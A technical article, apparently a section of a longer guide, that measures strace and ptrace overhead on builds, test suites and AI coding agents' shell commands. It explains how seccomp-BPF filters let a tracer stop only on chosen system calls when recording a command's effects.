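Gregg (2014), in *strace Wow Much Syscall*, measured what he intended as a worst case. He had the copying program dd move 512,000 bytes from `/dev/zero` to `/dev/null` one byte at a time. Each byte takes a `read` and a `write`, so dd made about 1,024,000 calls and did almost nothing else. It finished in 0.104 seconds untraced and in 45.96 seconds under strace, 442 times as long. The cost per call follows from the difference:

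```
(45.96 s - 0.10 s) / 1,024,000 calls = about 45 microseconds per call
```

Without strace, each call took about 0.1 microseconds. Gregg ran strace with `-eaccept`, which prints only `accept` calls. dd makes none, so strace had nothing to format or print, and nearly all of the 45 microseconds came from the stops. Printing fewer calls saves little time if the tracee still stops at every call.

Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) give a more recent figure in *SysComb*, which presents a tool that restricts the system calls a program may make at each phase of its run. To compare ways of intercepting calls, they averaged the time of one million consecutive `getpid` calls under each method. `getpid` only returns the caller's process ID, so almost all the extra time comes from interception. The test machine ran Linux 6.8 on a Threadripper 2950X processor.

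| Method | Average time per `getpid` |
|---|---|
| No interception | 166 ns |
| A preloaded library (`LD_PRELOAD`) | 200 ns |
| SysComb's eBPF program, inside the kernel | 297 ns |
| seccomp user notification | 5,167 ns |
| ptrace | 11,931 ns |

ptrace added about 11.8 microseconds per call. The row above it helps to explain why. With seccomp user notification, the kernel hands a call to another process and waits for an answer, which takes one trip to the observer and back. ptrace makes two such trips and costs a little over twice as much. A preloaded library, which needs no stops, added only 34 nanoseconds.

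The 45 and 12 microsecond figures come from different machines, kernels and tracers, so the gap between them doesn't show how much ptrace has improved since 2014. The blog post *Ptrace and You* reports that 10 million `getpid` calls took 0.82 seconds untraced and 13.18 seconds traced, which works out to a much lower figure of 1.2 extra microseconds per call. But the post describes the 0.82 seconds as user time, which excludes time spent in the kernel. If the traced figure is also user time, it omits most of the delay.

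A reasonable rough estimate of tracing overhead is 12 microseconds per call on a recent machine, and a pessimistic one is 45. Tracing an `openat` should take somewhat longer than tracing a `getpid` on the same machine, since the tracer also has to fetch and record a pathname.

### Estimating the added time

The simplest model for a command that runs one process at a time is a multiplication:

```
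added time = number of system calls * cost per call
```

Here it is for two invented commands. The untraced times and the call counts are assumptions.

| | Compute-heavy command | File-heavy command |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Compiling one large file with heavy optimisation | Searching a tree of small source files |
| Untraced time | 60 s | 2 s |
| System calls | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Added time at 12 µs per call | 0.24 s | 6 s |
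| Added time at 45 µs per call | 0.9 s | 22.5 s |
| Traced time compared with untraced | 0.4% to 1.5% longer | 4 to 12 times as long |

Strace adds less than a second to the command that normally takes a minute, and at least six seconds to the one that takes two. A command's normal run time is therefore a poor guide to its run time under strace.

Tracing can slow a real program even more than the file-heavy example. *What strace -c taught me about a fast CLI*, a developer's blog post, describes a small Go program that counts the lines in every text file under a directory. On 30,600 files it took 0.32 seconds untraced, and strace counted 664,447 system calls. At 12 microseconds per call, tracing would add 8 seconds and make the run about 26 times as long.

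Much of that came from waste that few users would notice. The program checked every parent directory of each file, so it made about seven `newfstatat` calls per file, and it read files through a 1 KiB buffer. After the developer fixed both problems, the program made 217,161 calls. Its untraced time fell only from 0.32 to 0.27 seconds, but the model's estimate of the time added by tracing fell from 8 seconds to 2.6. An agent's test suite may contain plenty of code like the first version, because people have no reason to fix it in ordinary use.

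Tracing can raise some of strace's call counts, though the post treats them as unaffected. In the first version, 112,511 of the calls were `nanosleep`, which Go's runtime calls while its threads wait for work, so a slower run leaves time for more of them. Counts of the calls that open, check and read files aren't inflated this way. The 190 seconds that the post gives as the traced run's elapsed time is strace's total across several threads, some of which were waiting at the same moment, so the run may have taken far less.

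The model has other weaknesses. In *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024) compared tools that record which files and processes produced a result. They warn that a workload's running time under such tools isn't a linear function of its counts of calls. Some calls take longer to decode than others, such as an `execve` with hundreds of arguments. Each switch to the tracer also pushes some of the program's data out of the processor's caches, which slows the computation after the call. The model can distinguish a 1% slowdown from a tenfold one, but not an 80% slowdown from a 120% one.

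Log size grows with the number of calls too. If an average line takes 100 bytes, the Go program's first version produces a log of about 66 MB, and a build with 10 million calls produces one of about 1 GB.

Tracing also distorts the times in the log. Gregg warns about this for two strace options, `-ttt`, which prints when each call began, and `-T`, which prints how long it took. An effect log can use the timestamps to order events, but anyone investigating a slow build should measure it without tracing.

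### Doing less at each stop

As long as the tracee stops at every call, strace can't avoid the context switches, but it can do less work between them. In 2012, Vlasenko made strace read memory in blocks, which cut the time of a traced `ls -l` by 28%. *strace: fight for performance* (Syromyatnikov, 2020), the abstract of a talk at the developers' conference FOSDEM, lists later optimisations, such as caching frequently used data and avoiding strace's own system calls where possible, but gives no timings for them. `PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO` should also reduce the work strace does at each stop.

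*LaForge* (2021) describes a build system that traces the commands it runs and avoids some ptrace stops. It injects a small shared library into each command. For a few common C library functions, the library notifies LaForge through shared memory instead of letting ptrace stop the process. This reduced the tracing overhead by at least 10%. Static binaries still need ordinary stops.

A tracer can also slow a program much more by doing extra work while the program is stopped. ReproZip, which Grayson and colleagues also tested, uses ptrace as strace does, but also copies files that the program is about to read or append to. For the file-copying command `cp`, strace added 380% to the running time and ReproZip added 5,791%. If an effect log includes a hash of each changed file, the hashes should therefore be computed after the command has finished, where possible.

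### Measured slowdowns

The best-known measurement of a whole build is a compilation of the Linux kernel. Chaignon (2020), in *strace –seccomp-bpf*, ran it with as many parallel jobs as the machine had processors. It took 12 minutes 27 seconds untraced and 24 minutes 54 seconds under `strace -f -econnect`. The build took twice as long although strace printed only its `connect` calls, of which a kernel build makes few if any. (With a seccomp filter, most of the added time disappeared.)

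The doubling may be an underestimate for other machines. In an earlier post, *Introducing strace --seccomp-bpf*, Chaignon (2019) said that disk writes limited his kernel build. A tracer can use processor time that would otherwise be spent waiting for the disk, so a machine with faster storage would probably show a larger slowdown. The slides also show the untraced build first and the traced one second, after `make clean`. If Chaignon ran them in that order, the traced build may have run faster because its source files were already in memory.

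Other projects slow down by a similar amount. *Identifying Bugs in Make and JVM-Oriented Builds* (2020) describes a tool that finds mistakes in build files by running the builds under strace. For both Make and Gradle, nine in ten projects slowed by a factor of about two or less. Most of the overhead came from strace, according to the study.

Grayson and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown. They ran each workload three times on a laptop processor with Linux 6.1 and restricted it to a single core. Their strace configuration recorded calls that involve files, sockets and processes, but left out `read`, `write` and the calls that send and receive data. These are the results closest to an agent's work, with two compute-heavy workloads for comparison:

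| Workload | Time added by strace |
|---|---|
| BLAST, a search of genetic sequences | 2% |
| CPU benchmarks | 16% |
| Typesetting with LaTeX | 40% |
| Python data science scripts | 84% |
| Building packages with Spack | 111% |
| Unpacking archives | 114% |
| Checking out a repository | 160% |
| Compiling with gcc | 206% |
| Small utilities | 280% |
| Copying files with `cp` | 380% |

The order is roughly what the model predicts. The workloads at the top mostly compute, and those at the bottom mostly move files or start programs. The small utilities include GNU hello, which prints a greeting and exits. Nearly all its system calls come from the dynamic linker and the C library at startup. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (2019) reports that strace slowed three short benchmark utilities by 113% on average, while SystemTap, which traces from inside the kernel,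 slowed them by less than 10%.

Grayson and colleagues report that strace added only 3% to the running time of lmbench, which is hard to believe because lmbench's tests mostly repeat a single system call many times. lmbench normally chooses the number of repetitions by how fast the machine seems to be, so when it runs slowly it can do less work and finish in about the same time. Grayson and colleagues advise users to set a fixed number of repetitions, but an adjustment of this kind may still have hidden most of the slowdown.

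Much of the cost comes from ptrace. In the same experiments, fsatrace, which records file accesses through a preloaded library, added 4% to the gcc compilation, while strace added 206%. But fsatrace records much less than strace, and doesn't record which processes started which programs. eBPF also avoids ptrace's stops. Houssel and colleagues found that eBPF programs recording the start of one kind of system call added between 0.8% and 9.1% to CPU time, with file creation at the top of the range. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, which are for elapsed time and cover many kinds of call.

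#### Test suites and package installs

There appear to be no published measurements of test suites, or of npm, pip or apt installs, under ptrace. The build measurements all predate 2025. The closest to a measured install is Spack, a package manager for scientific software that usually compiles packages from source. An npm install mostly downloads archives and unpacks many small files. Tracing doesn't slow the network, and the overhead on the local work is probably similar to that in the unpacking row.

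The slowdown varies too much between test suites to give one figure. A suite of Python unit tests makes a burst of system calls when it imports its modules and may then make very few for a while. A suite that tests a command-line tool by starting it hundreds of times resembles the small utilities, which took almost four times as long when traced. If a suite mostly queries a database server that was already running before the trace began, the server's work runs at full speed.

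It is easy to measure one's own project. These commands, run on two fresh copies of it, give the answer directly:

```
time make test
time strace -f -o trace.log make test
```

Each should run several times, because the first run may have to read files from disk that will already be in memory for later runs. If the traced run is much slower, `strace -f -c make test` prints a table of how many times the suite made each system call. A very large number of `newfstatat` or `read` calls may point to code like the Go program's. If the user has sufficient privileges, `perf stat -e raw_syscalls:sys_enter make test` counts the calls without stopping the tests, so the total excludes any calls that the suite makes only because strace slows it down.

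### Why parallel builds slow down more

`make -j16` can run 16 compilers at once, but strace handles their stops one at a time. While it handles one compiler's `openat`, another that reaches a `read` has to wait. The more processes there are, the more often several are waiting at once.

Two limits apply. If the tracer keeps up, each process suffers only its own delays, and because the processes run side by side, the delays overlap. If the tracer doesn't keep up, the build can't finish before the tracer has handled every stop, however many cores the machine has. The traced time is then at least the larger of these two amounts:

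```
untraced time + (calls * delay per call) / jobs
calls * tracer's working time per call
```

Suppose a build needs 960 seconds on one core, divides perfectly among any number of cores and makes 10 million system calls. Each traced call delays its process by 12 microseconds, and the tracer is busy for 8 of those microseconds. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the effect.

| Parallel jobs | Untraced | If the tracer keeps up | Tracer's total work | Traced, at least | Slowdown |
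|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 s | 1,080 s | 80 s | 1,080 s | 13% |
| 4 | 240 s | 270 s | 80 s | 270 s | 13% |
| 16 | 60 s | 67.5 s | 80 s | 80 s | 33% |
| 32 | 30 s | 33.8 s | 80 s | 80 s | 167% |

The build makes the same calls in every row, but with 16 or more jobs, the tracer's 80 seconds of work determines how long the traced build takes. Going from 16 cores to 32 halves the untraced time but doesn't change the traced time. A slowdown measured on a laptop may therefore be far too low for a large build server. The single-core results from Grayson and colleagues don't include this effect.

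*LaForge*'s tracer is also single-threaded, partly so that it can record all system calls in a single order. According to *LaForge*, this serialises the commands' system calls but lets their computation run in parallel, and it adds little overhead because build tools spend most of their time computing. The overhead is small in the first two rows of the table, but not once there are enough cores to do the computing quickly.

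The kernel accepts ptrace requests for a tracee only from the thread that is tracing it, and it attaches each new child to that same thread. With `strace -f`, one thread therefore handles every stop in the build. Adding threads to the tracer does not by itself change this, but the extra threads can take over work that needs no ptrace request, such as formatting lines, hashing files and writing the log.

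The program build-recorder uses ptrace to record what a build depends on. One of its developers, Valasiadis (2023), reported in *strace's performance overhead on multithreaded processes*, a message to strace's mailing list, that builds suffer a lot from ptrace's effect on programs with many threads because they are highly parallel. An experimental version of build-recorder with a pool of threads made better use of the processor than strace did on the same tests. The message contains no timings, so it confirms the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

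A busy tracer can also delay some tracees more than others. If `waitpid` keeps returning a thread that makes calls very quickly, other stopped threads may wait a long time. strace now queues the waiting threads before handling any of them, so each gets a turn. According to Syromyatnikov, Red Hat Enterprise Linux had carried this change as its own patch for almost 10 years. The change spreads the delay more evenly but doesn't reduce the number of stops strace has to handle.

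An agent can divide the tracing work by running simultaneous commands under separate strace processes. A user could also run each compiler in a build under its own strace, for example with `make CC="strace -f -o cc.log -A gcc"`, where `-A` makes strace append to the log. But this records only the compilers, not make itself or the other programs it starts, and lines from different compilers would mix in the one file. It is therefore usually unsuitable for an effect log of the whole command.

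### How much of an agent's session slows down

Most of the shell commands that agents run finish quickly. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 430,000 tool calls collected from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, uses a larger version of the data to break shell commands down into the programs they ran. `echo` accounted for 18.1% of these, `grep` for 10.1%, `sed` for 9.1% and `head` for 6.4%. Searches and file-slicing tools such as `grep`, `sed` and `tail` typically took from a few to a few tens of milliseconds, while `docker`, pytest and Python scripts took seconds.

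These timings are rough. They cover only commands that ran a single program, which were 71% of Codex's commands but 15% of Claude Code's. Codex also reports times in whole seconds, so many of its short commands appear to have taken no time.

Tracing a short command makes little difference to the user, even if the command takes several times as long. An average request led to 10.8 tool calls, and Claude Code's shell commands ran 5.6 programs each. If every tool call were such a command, and each program were a small utility making 150 system calls, the request would involve about 60 programs and 9,000 system calls. Tracing would add about 0.1 seconds at 12 microseconds per system call, and starting strace adds a few milliseconds per command. By comparison, the median step in which a model generated its output took 5.7 seconds, according to Zhu and colleagues.

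Codex already adds more delay than that to each tool call. Zhu and colleagues found that the time from call to result exceeded the execution time Codex reported by a median of 0.13 seconds, as long as about 11,000 traced system calls would take.

The slowdown from tracing matters mainly for long commands. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of total tool time. In half of all requests, tools took 0.3 seconds or less in total. A user would therefore notice no slowdown in most requests, but a large one in the few that run a full build or test suite.

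The two data sets allow a rough estimate of the average effect. Tools took 59.8% of the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer, and shell commands took 56.6% of tool time in the website's larger data set, so shell commands took about a third of the response time. If tracing doubled how long every command took, an average request would take about 5.8 minutes instead of 4.3.

The true figure is probably lower. Tracing doesn't slow the part of shell time spent waiting for downloads, containers or remote machines, and it may have little effect on Python scripts that train a model or process data, if they spend most of their time computing. The developers were also researchers recording their own work, which may include longer experiments than an ordinary software project would.

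The delay is an even smaller share of a whole session, because agents spend most of their time waiting for people. Even when Zhu and colleagues capped each human pause at an hour, tools took only 21.2% of the session. With that cap, doubling the running time of shell commands would lengthen the session by about 12%.

A slower command can also make the next model call more expensive. Providers cache an agent's earlier context and charge much less for text they can reuse. One of Anthropic's price tiers keeps cached text for five minutes, so if a build takes four minutes untraced and eight under strace, the cached context may have expired by the time the result arrives. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus, a median context of 126,000 tokens costs about 6 cents to read from the cache and 79 cents to store again.

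## Using seccomp filters to stop only on chosen system calls

strace's `-e trace=` option selects which system calls appear in the log, but the kernel still stops the process at every call, and strace discards the ones that the user didn't choose. The stops account for most of the cost, which is why `-econnect` still doubled the time of Chaignon's kernel build.

To avoid the unwanted stops, the kernel has to do the selecting. The `--seccomp-bpf` option, which strace has had since version 5.3 in 2019, arranges this:

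```
strace -f --seccomp-bpf -e trace=execve,openat,rename,unlink -o trace.log make test
```

### What a seccomp filter does

seccomp is a Linux feature for restricting the system calls that a process can make. Since Linux 3.5, a process has been able to attach a filter to itself, which is a small program that the kernel runs before each of the process's system calls. Chrome's sandbox is a well-known user. Filters use classic BPF, a simple instruction set that is older and more limited than eBPF.

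The filter returns a number that tells the kernel what to do with the call. Linux manual pages' *seccomp(2)* lists these actions, from highest to lowest precedence:

| Action | Effect on the call |
|---|---|
| `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_PROCESS` | The kernel kills the process |
| `SECCOMP_RET_KILL_THREAD` | The kernel kills the thread |
| `SECCOMP_RET_TRAP` | The call doesn't run, and the thread gets a signal |
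| `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO` | The call doesn't run, and returns an error chosen by the filter |
| `SECCOMP_RET_USER_NOTIF` | A supervising process decides |
| `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` | The thread stops and the kernel notifies its tracer |
| `SECCOMP_RET_LOG` | The call runs, and the kernel logs it |
| `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` | The call runs |

strace's filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` for the chosen calls and `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` for the rest. `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` had a different original purpose, according to Chaignon. It let a sandbox pass a call to another process that could examine arguments the filter couldn't read.

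### From the seccomp stop to the exit stop

Suppose strace is tracing sed with the command above. sed reads `config.toml`, writes its temporary file and renames it:

1. strace resumes sed with `PTRACE_CONT`, which doesn't stop it at system calls.
2. sed calls `read` and `write`. The filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW` each time, so the calls run without a stop.
3. sed calls `rename`. The filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE`, and the kernel halts sed before the call runs. This is the seccomp stop, and its status word is `0x7057f`.
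4. strace reads the call's number, its arguments and the two pathnames, as it would at an entry stop.
5. strace resumes sed with `PTRACE_SYSCALL`. The kernel renames the file and halts sed at the exit stop, where strace reads the result.
6. strace resumes sed with `PTRACE_CONT` again.

A filter runs only before a call, so strace has to use `PTRACE_SYSCALL` to get the stop after the call (step 5). The process therefore still stops twice for each chosen call, but doesn't stop for any others.

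The tracer must also set the option `PTRACE_O_TRACESECCOMP`. Without it, the kernel doesn't notify the tracer, and the chosen call fails with `ENOSYS`.

#### The change in Linux 4.8

Before Linux 4.8, each chosen call stopped the process three times. The kernel ran the filter before the entry stop, so a tracer that resumed the process from the seccomp stop with `PTRACE_SYSCALL` reached the entry stop of the same call and had to use `PTRACE_SYSCALL` again to reach the exit stop. Linux 4.8 moved the entry stop before the filter, and Fischer, in *[PATCH 2/2] ptrace.2*, added this change to the ptrace manual. strace skips the entry stop because it uses `PTRACE_CONT` between chosen calls.

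On an old kernel, a filter could make tracing slower. Each chosen call caused three stops instead of two, so the filter reduced the total number of stops only if it stopped on fewer than two-thirds of all calls.

A tracer that expects the seccomp stop and the entry stop in one order will misread them on a kernel that uses the other order. According to Chaignon and Chen (2019), in *[PATCH v6 1/3] Introduce seccomp-assisted syscall filtering*, strace tests for the order by starting a small child process with a filter that traces only `gettid` and checking which stop arrives first.

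#### New child processes

A child inherits its parent's filter and keeps it when it execs another program. strace still treats each new child as unfiltered until its first seccomp stop. Until then, strace resumes the child with `PTRACE_SYSCALL`, so the child stops at every system call, as in an ordinary trace.

A new child process runs with full tracing overhead until it makes a call that the filter stops on. In a build this phase is usually short, because strace's filter always stops at `execve`, even if the user hasn't chosen it, and most children exec another program almost at once. If a test runner forks workers without an exec, each worker runs with the full overhead until it makes its first chosen call. If the user chose only `connect`, a worker that never opens a connection would get no benefit from the filter.

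### A short filter and strace's two matching methods

This filter, in the notation of the kernel's BPF assembler, stops an x86-64 program at four calls:

```
       ld  [4]                 /* load the architecture */
       jne #0xc000003e, trace  /* not x86-64: stop */
       ld  [0]                 /* load the system call number */
       jge #0x40000000, trace  /* an x32 call: stop */
       jeq #59, trace          /* execve */
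       jeq #82, trace          /* rename */
       jeq #87, trace          /* unlink */
       jeq #257, trace         /* openat */
       ret #0x7fff0000         /* SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW */
trace: ret #0x7ff00000         /* SECCOMP_RET_TRACE */
```

`ld` loads a value, the instructions that begin with `j` compare it with a constant and jump, and `ret` ends the filter. Without the first two lines, the filter would let a 32-bit `unlink`, which has a different number, run without a stop. x32 programs have the same architecture code as ordinary 64-bit programs, but their call numbers have an extra high bit, which the fourth line tests. This filter stops 32-bit and x32 programs at every call and leaves the selection to the tracer. strace's own filter contains a separate list for each.

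This filter uses the linear method, which compares the call's number with each chosen number in turn. strace shortens the list by treating consecutive numbers as a range. A single number takes one instruction, and a range of any length takes two. On x86-64, `read`, `write`, `open`, `close`, `stat` and `fstat` are numbers 0 to 5, so two instructions cover all six.

The other method is a bit array. strace divides the call numbers into groups of 32 and stores each group as a 32-bit value, in which a 1 marks a chosen call. The four calls above would have these positions:

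| System call | Number | Group (number divided by 32) | Bit (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execve` | 59 | 1 | 27 |
| `rename` | 82 | 2 | 18 |
| `unlink` | 87 | 2 | 23 |
| `openat` | 257 | 8 | 1 |

When a program calls `openat`, the filter calculates that the call is in group 8 and checks bit 1 of that group's value. Classic BPF can't jump to a calculated position, so the filter finds group 8 by comparing the group number with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The search is still linear, but it covers about 15 groups instead of several hundred calls.

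In Chen and Chaignon's code in *filter seccomp*, a group takes one instruction if all or none of its calls are chosen, and three otherwise. The initial calculation takes another seven on x86-64. With 15 groups, the four calls above would need 28 instructions with the bit array and four comparisons with the linear method. But the bit array never needs more than 52 instructions, while the linear method needs 100 comparisons for 100 scattered numbers. Since version 5.4, strace has generated both filters and used the shorter one (strace, 2019).

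The shorter filter isn't always faster. Calls the user hasn't chosen are usually the most common, and in a linear filter they go through every comparison before the kernel lets them run. strace also checks for 32-bit and x32 programs before ordinary 64-bit ones, even though 64-bit programs are the most common. Chen and Chaignon acknowledge in their comments that this may slow matching on average.

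Since Linux 5.11, the kernel can work out in advance which system call numbers a filter always allows, and it doesn't run the filter for them. This analysis supports only a few kinds of instruction, including those in strace's linear filters but not the shift instructions in its bit-array filters. On these kernels, a linear filter could therefore be faster even if it is slightly longer.

### How much time a filter saves

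The cost model for an unfiltered trace multiplied the number of system calls by the cost per call. With a filter, only a share of the calls pay that cost, but every call may pay a small amount for the filter itself. gVisor (2024), a sandbox that filters its own system calls, describes this as a cost on every legitimate call. The model becomes:

```
added time = calls * (share that stop * cost per stopped call + cost of filter)
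```

The Go program that counts lines in 30,600 files is a good test case because it made 664,447 system calls in 0.32 seconds. We assume that it opens each file once and calls `newfstatat` seven times per file, that a stopped call takes 12 microseconds, and that running the filter takes 0.05 microseconds.

| Calls that stop | Number | Share | Added time | Traced time compared with untraced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
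| Every call, with no filter | 664,447 | 100% | 8.0 s | 26 times as long |
| All calls that take a file name (`%file`) | 244,800 | 37% | 3.0 s | 10 times as long |
| `openat` | 30,600 | 5% | 0.4 s | 2.3 times as long |
| `openat`, only when opening for writing | almost none | about 0% | 0.03 s | 10% longer |

The choice of calls makes a large difference. strace's `%file` class is convenient, but it includes `newfstatat`, which looks up a file's details and changes nothing. Leaving it out removes seven-eighths of the remaining stops. (The last row needs a custom tracer, because strace's filters don't test arguments.)

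A filter is worthwhile even if it avoids few stops. With these timings, avoiding one stop saves as much time as running the filter 240 times takes.

Parallel builds gain more, because fewer stops have to wait for strace's single thread. In the earlier example, a build with 10 million calls took 30 seconds on 32 cores but at least 80 seconds when traced, because the tracer needed 8 microseconds per call. If only one call in ten stops, the tracer has 8 seconds of work and can keep up. The build would then take about 30.4 seconds, which is 1% longer than untraced instead of at least 167%. The filter runs in the process that makes the call, so the time spent filtering is spread across the cores.

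#### The filtered kernel build

In his 2019 post, Chaignon reported that `--seccomp-bpf` made a traced kernel build about twice as fast when he traced only `connect` calls. With the filter, the build was only slightly slower than with no tracing. This fits his later slides, in which an ordinary trace doubled the build time, though they don't include a time for a filtered build.

Stopping only on `connect` during a kernel build is close to the best possible case for a seccomp filter. The build makes only a few `connect` calls, all to local sockets, so it almost never stopped. An effect log must also include calls that open files, and a build makes far more of those, so the filter would save less.

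strace's test suite contains another indication. The test by Chaignon, in *filter_seccomp-perf.test*, counts how many `chdir` calls a program completes while strace traces only `fchdir`. It passes if the program completes at least six times as many with the filter as without it. Six is a minimum that the test must reach on any machine, so the actual ratio may be much higher. The getpid measurements by Rossi and colleagues, in which a traced call took about 70 times as long as an untraced one, suggest that it often is.

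The build result is seven years old, but the option appears to have changed little recently. Neither Levin's release notes for strace 7.0 nor *strace 7.2 released* (Levin, 2026) mentions `--seccomp-bpf`. A user can measure the saving on a particular project by timing `make test` under strace with and without `--seccomp-bpf`, using the same `-e trace=` list for both.

### Filtering on arguments

The kernel gives a filter the call's number, the architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call and the six argument values. A filter can test any numeric argument, but it can't test a pathname, because the argument contains only the pathname's address and a filter can't read the process's memory. Even if it could, Chaignon points out, the test would be unreliable because the filter would face the same race as a tracer that reads pathnames. Numeric arguments avoid this race because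 they are in the calling thread's registers, which other threads can't change.

The third argument of `openat` contains its flags, so a custom tracer can use a filter that ignores files opened only for reading. It can also ignore every `mmap` except shared mappings, because the flags of `mmap` are in the fourth argument. These lines would replace the end of the filter above:

```
        jeq #257, openat
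        jeq #9, mmap
        ret #0x7fff0000            /* SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW */
openat: ld  [32]                   /* third argument */
        jset #0x243, trace, allow  /* any of these bits set? */
mmap:   ld  [40]                   /* fourth argument */
        jset #0x1, trace, allow    /* a shared mapping? */
allow:  ret #0x7fff0000
trace:  ret #0x7ff00000            /* SECCOMP_RET_TRACE */
```

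The value `0x243` combines the flags `O_WRONLY`, `O_RDWR`, `O_CREAT` and `O_TRUNC`. The last two are needed because a program can create or empty a file while opening it only for reading. Each `ld` loads four bytes, which is the lower half of an argument on x86-64. That is enough because `openat` ignores the upper half of its flags.

Other ways of opening a file need their own rules. The older `open` has its flags in the second argument. `creat` can always create or empty a file, so the filter should stop at every call to it. The third argument of `openat2` is the address of a structure that contains the flags. The filter can't read that structure, so it can't tell reading from writing and has to stop at every `openat2` call. The tracer can then read the structure from the process's memory, with the same risk of a race.

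Ignoring reads has two disadvantages. The log will no longer show that a test opened `.env`, which a reviewer may care about more than any change to a file. The tracer also loses the information it needs to maintain its own table of descriptors. A program may open a directory for reading and then create a file relative to that directory's descriptor:

```
openat(AT_FDCWD, "build", O_RDONLY|O_DIRECTORY) = 5
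openat(5, "out.o", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT, 0644) = 6
```

The filter allows the first call without a stop, so the tracer has no record of what descriptor 5 refers to and must look up `/proc/<pid>/fd/5` when the second call stops. If the filter also allows `chdir` without a stop, the tracer must read the current directory from `/proc/<pid>/cwd`. These lookups add time only at the few calls that still stop.

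A filter can also attach a 16-bit label to `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE`. If it returns `0x7ff00001` for an open and `0x7ff00002` for a deletion, the tracer receives the 1 or 2 with the call's other details and can use it to choose which code handles the call.

### The main loop of a filtering tracer

The child process installs the filter on itself before it execs the command. An unprivileged child must first set the `no_new_privs` flag, or the kernel rejects the filter. The tracer should set `PTRACE_O_TRACESECCOMP` before the child calls `execve`. Otherwise the call fails with `ENOSYS` and the command never starts.

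The tracer's loop then chooses between `PTRACE_SYSCALL` and `PTRACE_CONT` at each stop:

```
on a seccomp stop from tid:
    info = PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO(tid)
    pending[tid] = info.nr, info.args, read_paths(tid, info)
    PTRACE_SYSCALL(tid, 0)              # continue to the exit stop
on an exit stop from tid:
    info = PTRACE_GET_SYSCALL_INFO(tid)
    log(tid, pending[tid], info.rval)
    delete pending[tid]
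    PTRACE_CONT(tid, 0)                 # continue to the next chosen call
on any other stop from tid:
    if tid is in pending: PTRACE_SYSCALL(tid, signal)
    else:                 PTRACE_CONT(tid, signal)
```

The last rule matters for `execve` because its exec event comes between the seccomp stop and the exit stop. If the tracer used `PTRACE_CONT` at that event, the exit stop wouldn't happen, and the `execve` would remain in `pending` without a result.

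The ptrace options that report forks, vforks, clones and execs work independently of the filter. A tracer can therefore follow every process in a build even if the filter doesn't select `clone` or `vfork`, and it can resume each new child with `PTRACE_CONT` from the start because the child inherits the filter. The filter needs to select only `execve` and `execveat`, so that the tracer can copy the program's path.

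### Limits of --seccomp-bpf

`--seccomp-bpf` is still off by default in strace 7.0, although Chaignon wrote in 2019 that it might become the default if it proved successful. Most of its restrictions exist because seccomp was originally designed to let a process permanently give up some of its abilities.

`--seccomp-bpf` requires `-f`, which makes strace follow child processes. Children inherit the filter, and a chosen call fails with `ENOSYS` ("Function not implemented") if the process has no tracer. If strace followed only the first process, every child that tried to open a file might fail with this error. In the 2019 version, `--seccomp-bpf` turned on `-f` automatically. Since version 5.6, released in April 2020, it has had no effect without `-f`, according to strace's release notes. A user who relies on the older behaviour therefore gets a trace of a single process, without the seccomp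 filter.

The `--seccomp-bpf` option doesn't work when strace attaches to a process with `-p`, because Linux has no way for one process to add a filter to another that is already running. If an agent keeps a shell open between commands, the user has to start that shell under strace to get a filtered trace of what it runs.

If strace can't set up the filter, it still traces the command but stops it at every system call. *strace(1)* lists three reasons this can happen: the filter has too many calls to test, the kernel doesn't offer seccomp, or something is already tracing strace. The log is still correct, but the command runs as slowly as it would without a filter.

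The fallback is easy to overlook, even though strace prints a message. In version 5.16 it reads "seccomp filter is requested but unavailable", and version 6.1's test script *filter_seccomp.sh* checks for the same words. The message goes to standard error even when `-o` sends the trace to a file, so an agent's wrapper script may mix it with the command's output or discard it. A script that depends on the filter should search standard error for this message.

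Version 5.16 prints a different message if there are "no syscalls to filter", which happens when the user doesn't supply an `-e trace=` list. The `-P` option, which limits the log to calls that access a given path, can't replace the list because the filter can't read paths.

A process can have several seccomp filters, and the kernel runs all of them at each system call and applies the action with the highest precedence. Suppose an agent's sandbox filter makes `connect` fail with `EPERM`. strace's filter returns `SECCOMP_RET_TRACE` for that call, but the sandbox's returns `SECCOMP_RET_ERRNO`, which has higher precedence. The call fails without a seccomp stop, so it doesn't appear in strace's log.

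An ordinary trace on Linux 4.8 or later would contain the failed `connect`, because the entry stop comes before the filters run. This matters more for a security review than for a list of effects, because the blocked call changed nothing but a reviewer may want to know that the command attempted it. The ordinary trace is therefore better for security reviews, even though it is slower.

In strace 5.16, setuid programs such as sudo can't gain root privileges when the user adds `--seccomp-bpf`. strace always sets the `no_new_privs` flag before it installs the filter, even when it runs as root, and the flag stays with the command and all its descendants. Running strace as root with `-u`, which normally lets setuid programs work, therefore doesn't help. A custom tracer with the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege could install a filter without setting the flag.

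If strace dies, the command's processes keep the filter, and any system call selected for tracing fails with `ENOSYS`. A build in this state could produce errors that make no sense to an agent. Since version 6.6, `--seccomp-bpf` has prevented this by turning on `--kill-on-exit`, which makes the kernel kill the traced processes when strace exits (strace, 2023).

This also changes what happens when an agent enforces a time limit by sending SIGKILL to strace. Killing strace now ends the command too, which is usually the intended result, but it also kills any service the command started and left running, such as a Gradle daemon.

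A process created with the `CLONE_UNTRACED` flag inherits the filter but has no tracer, so the system calls chosen for tracing fail even while strace is still running. These failures can stop the process from working, whereas strace without `--seccomp-bpf` would only miss what the process did.

The option is also incompatible with `--syscall-limit` and `-b`, both of which make strace detach from processes that would still have the filter.

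### seccomp user notification

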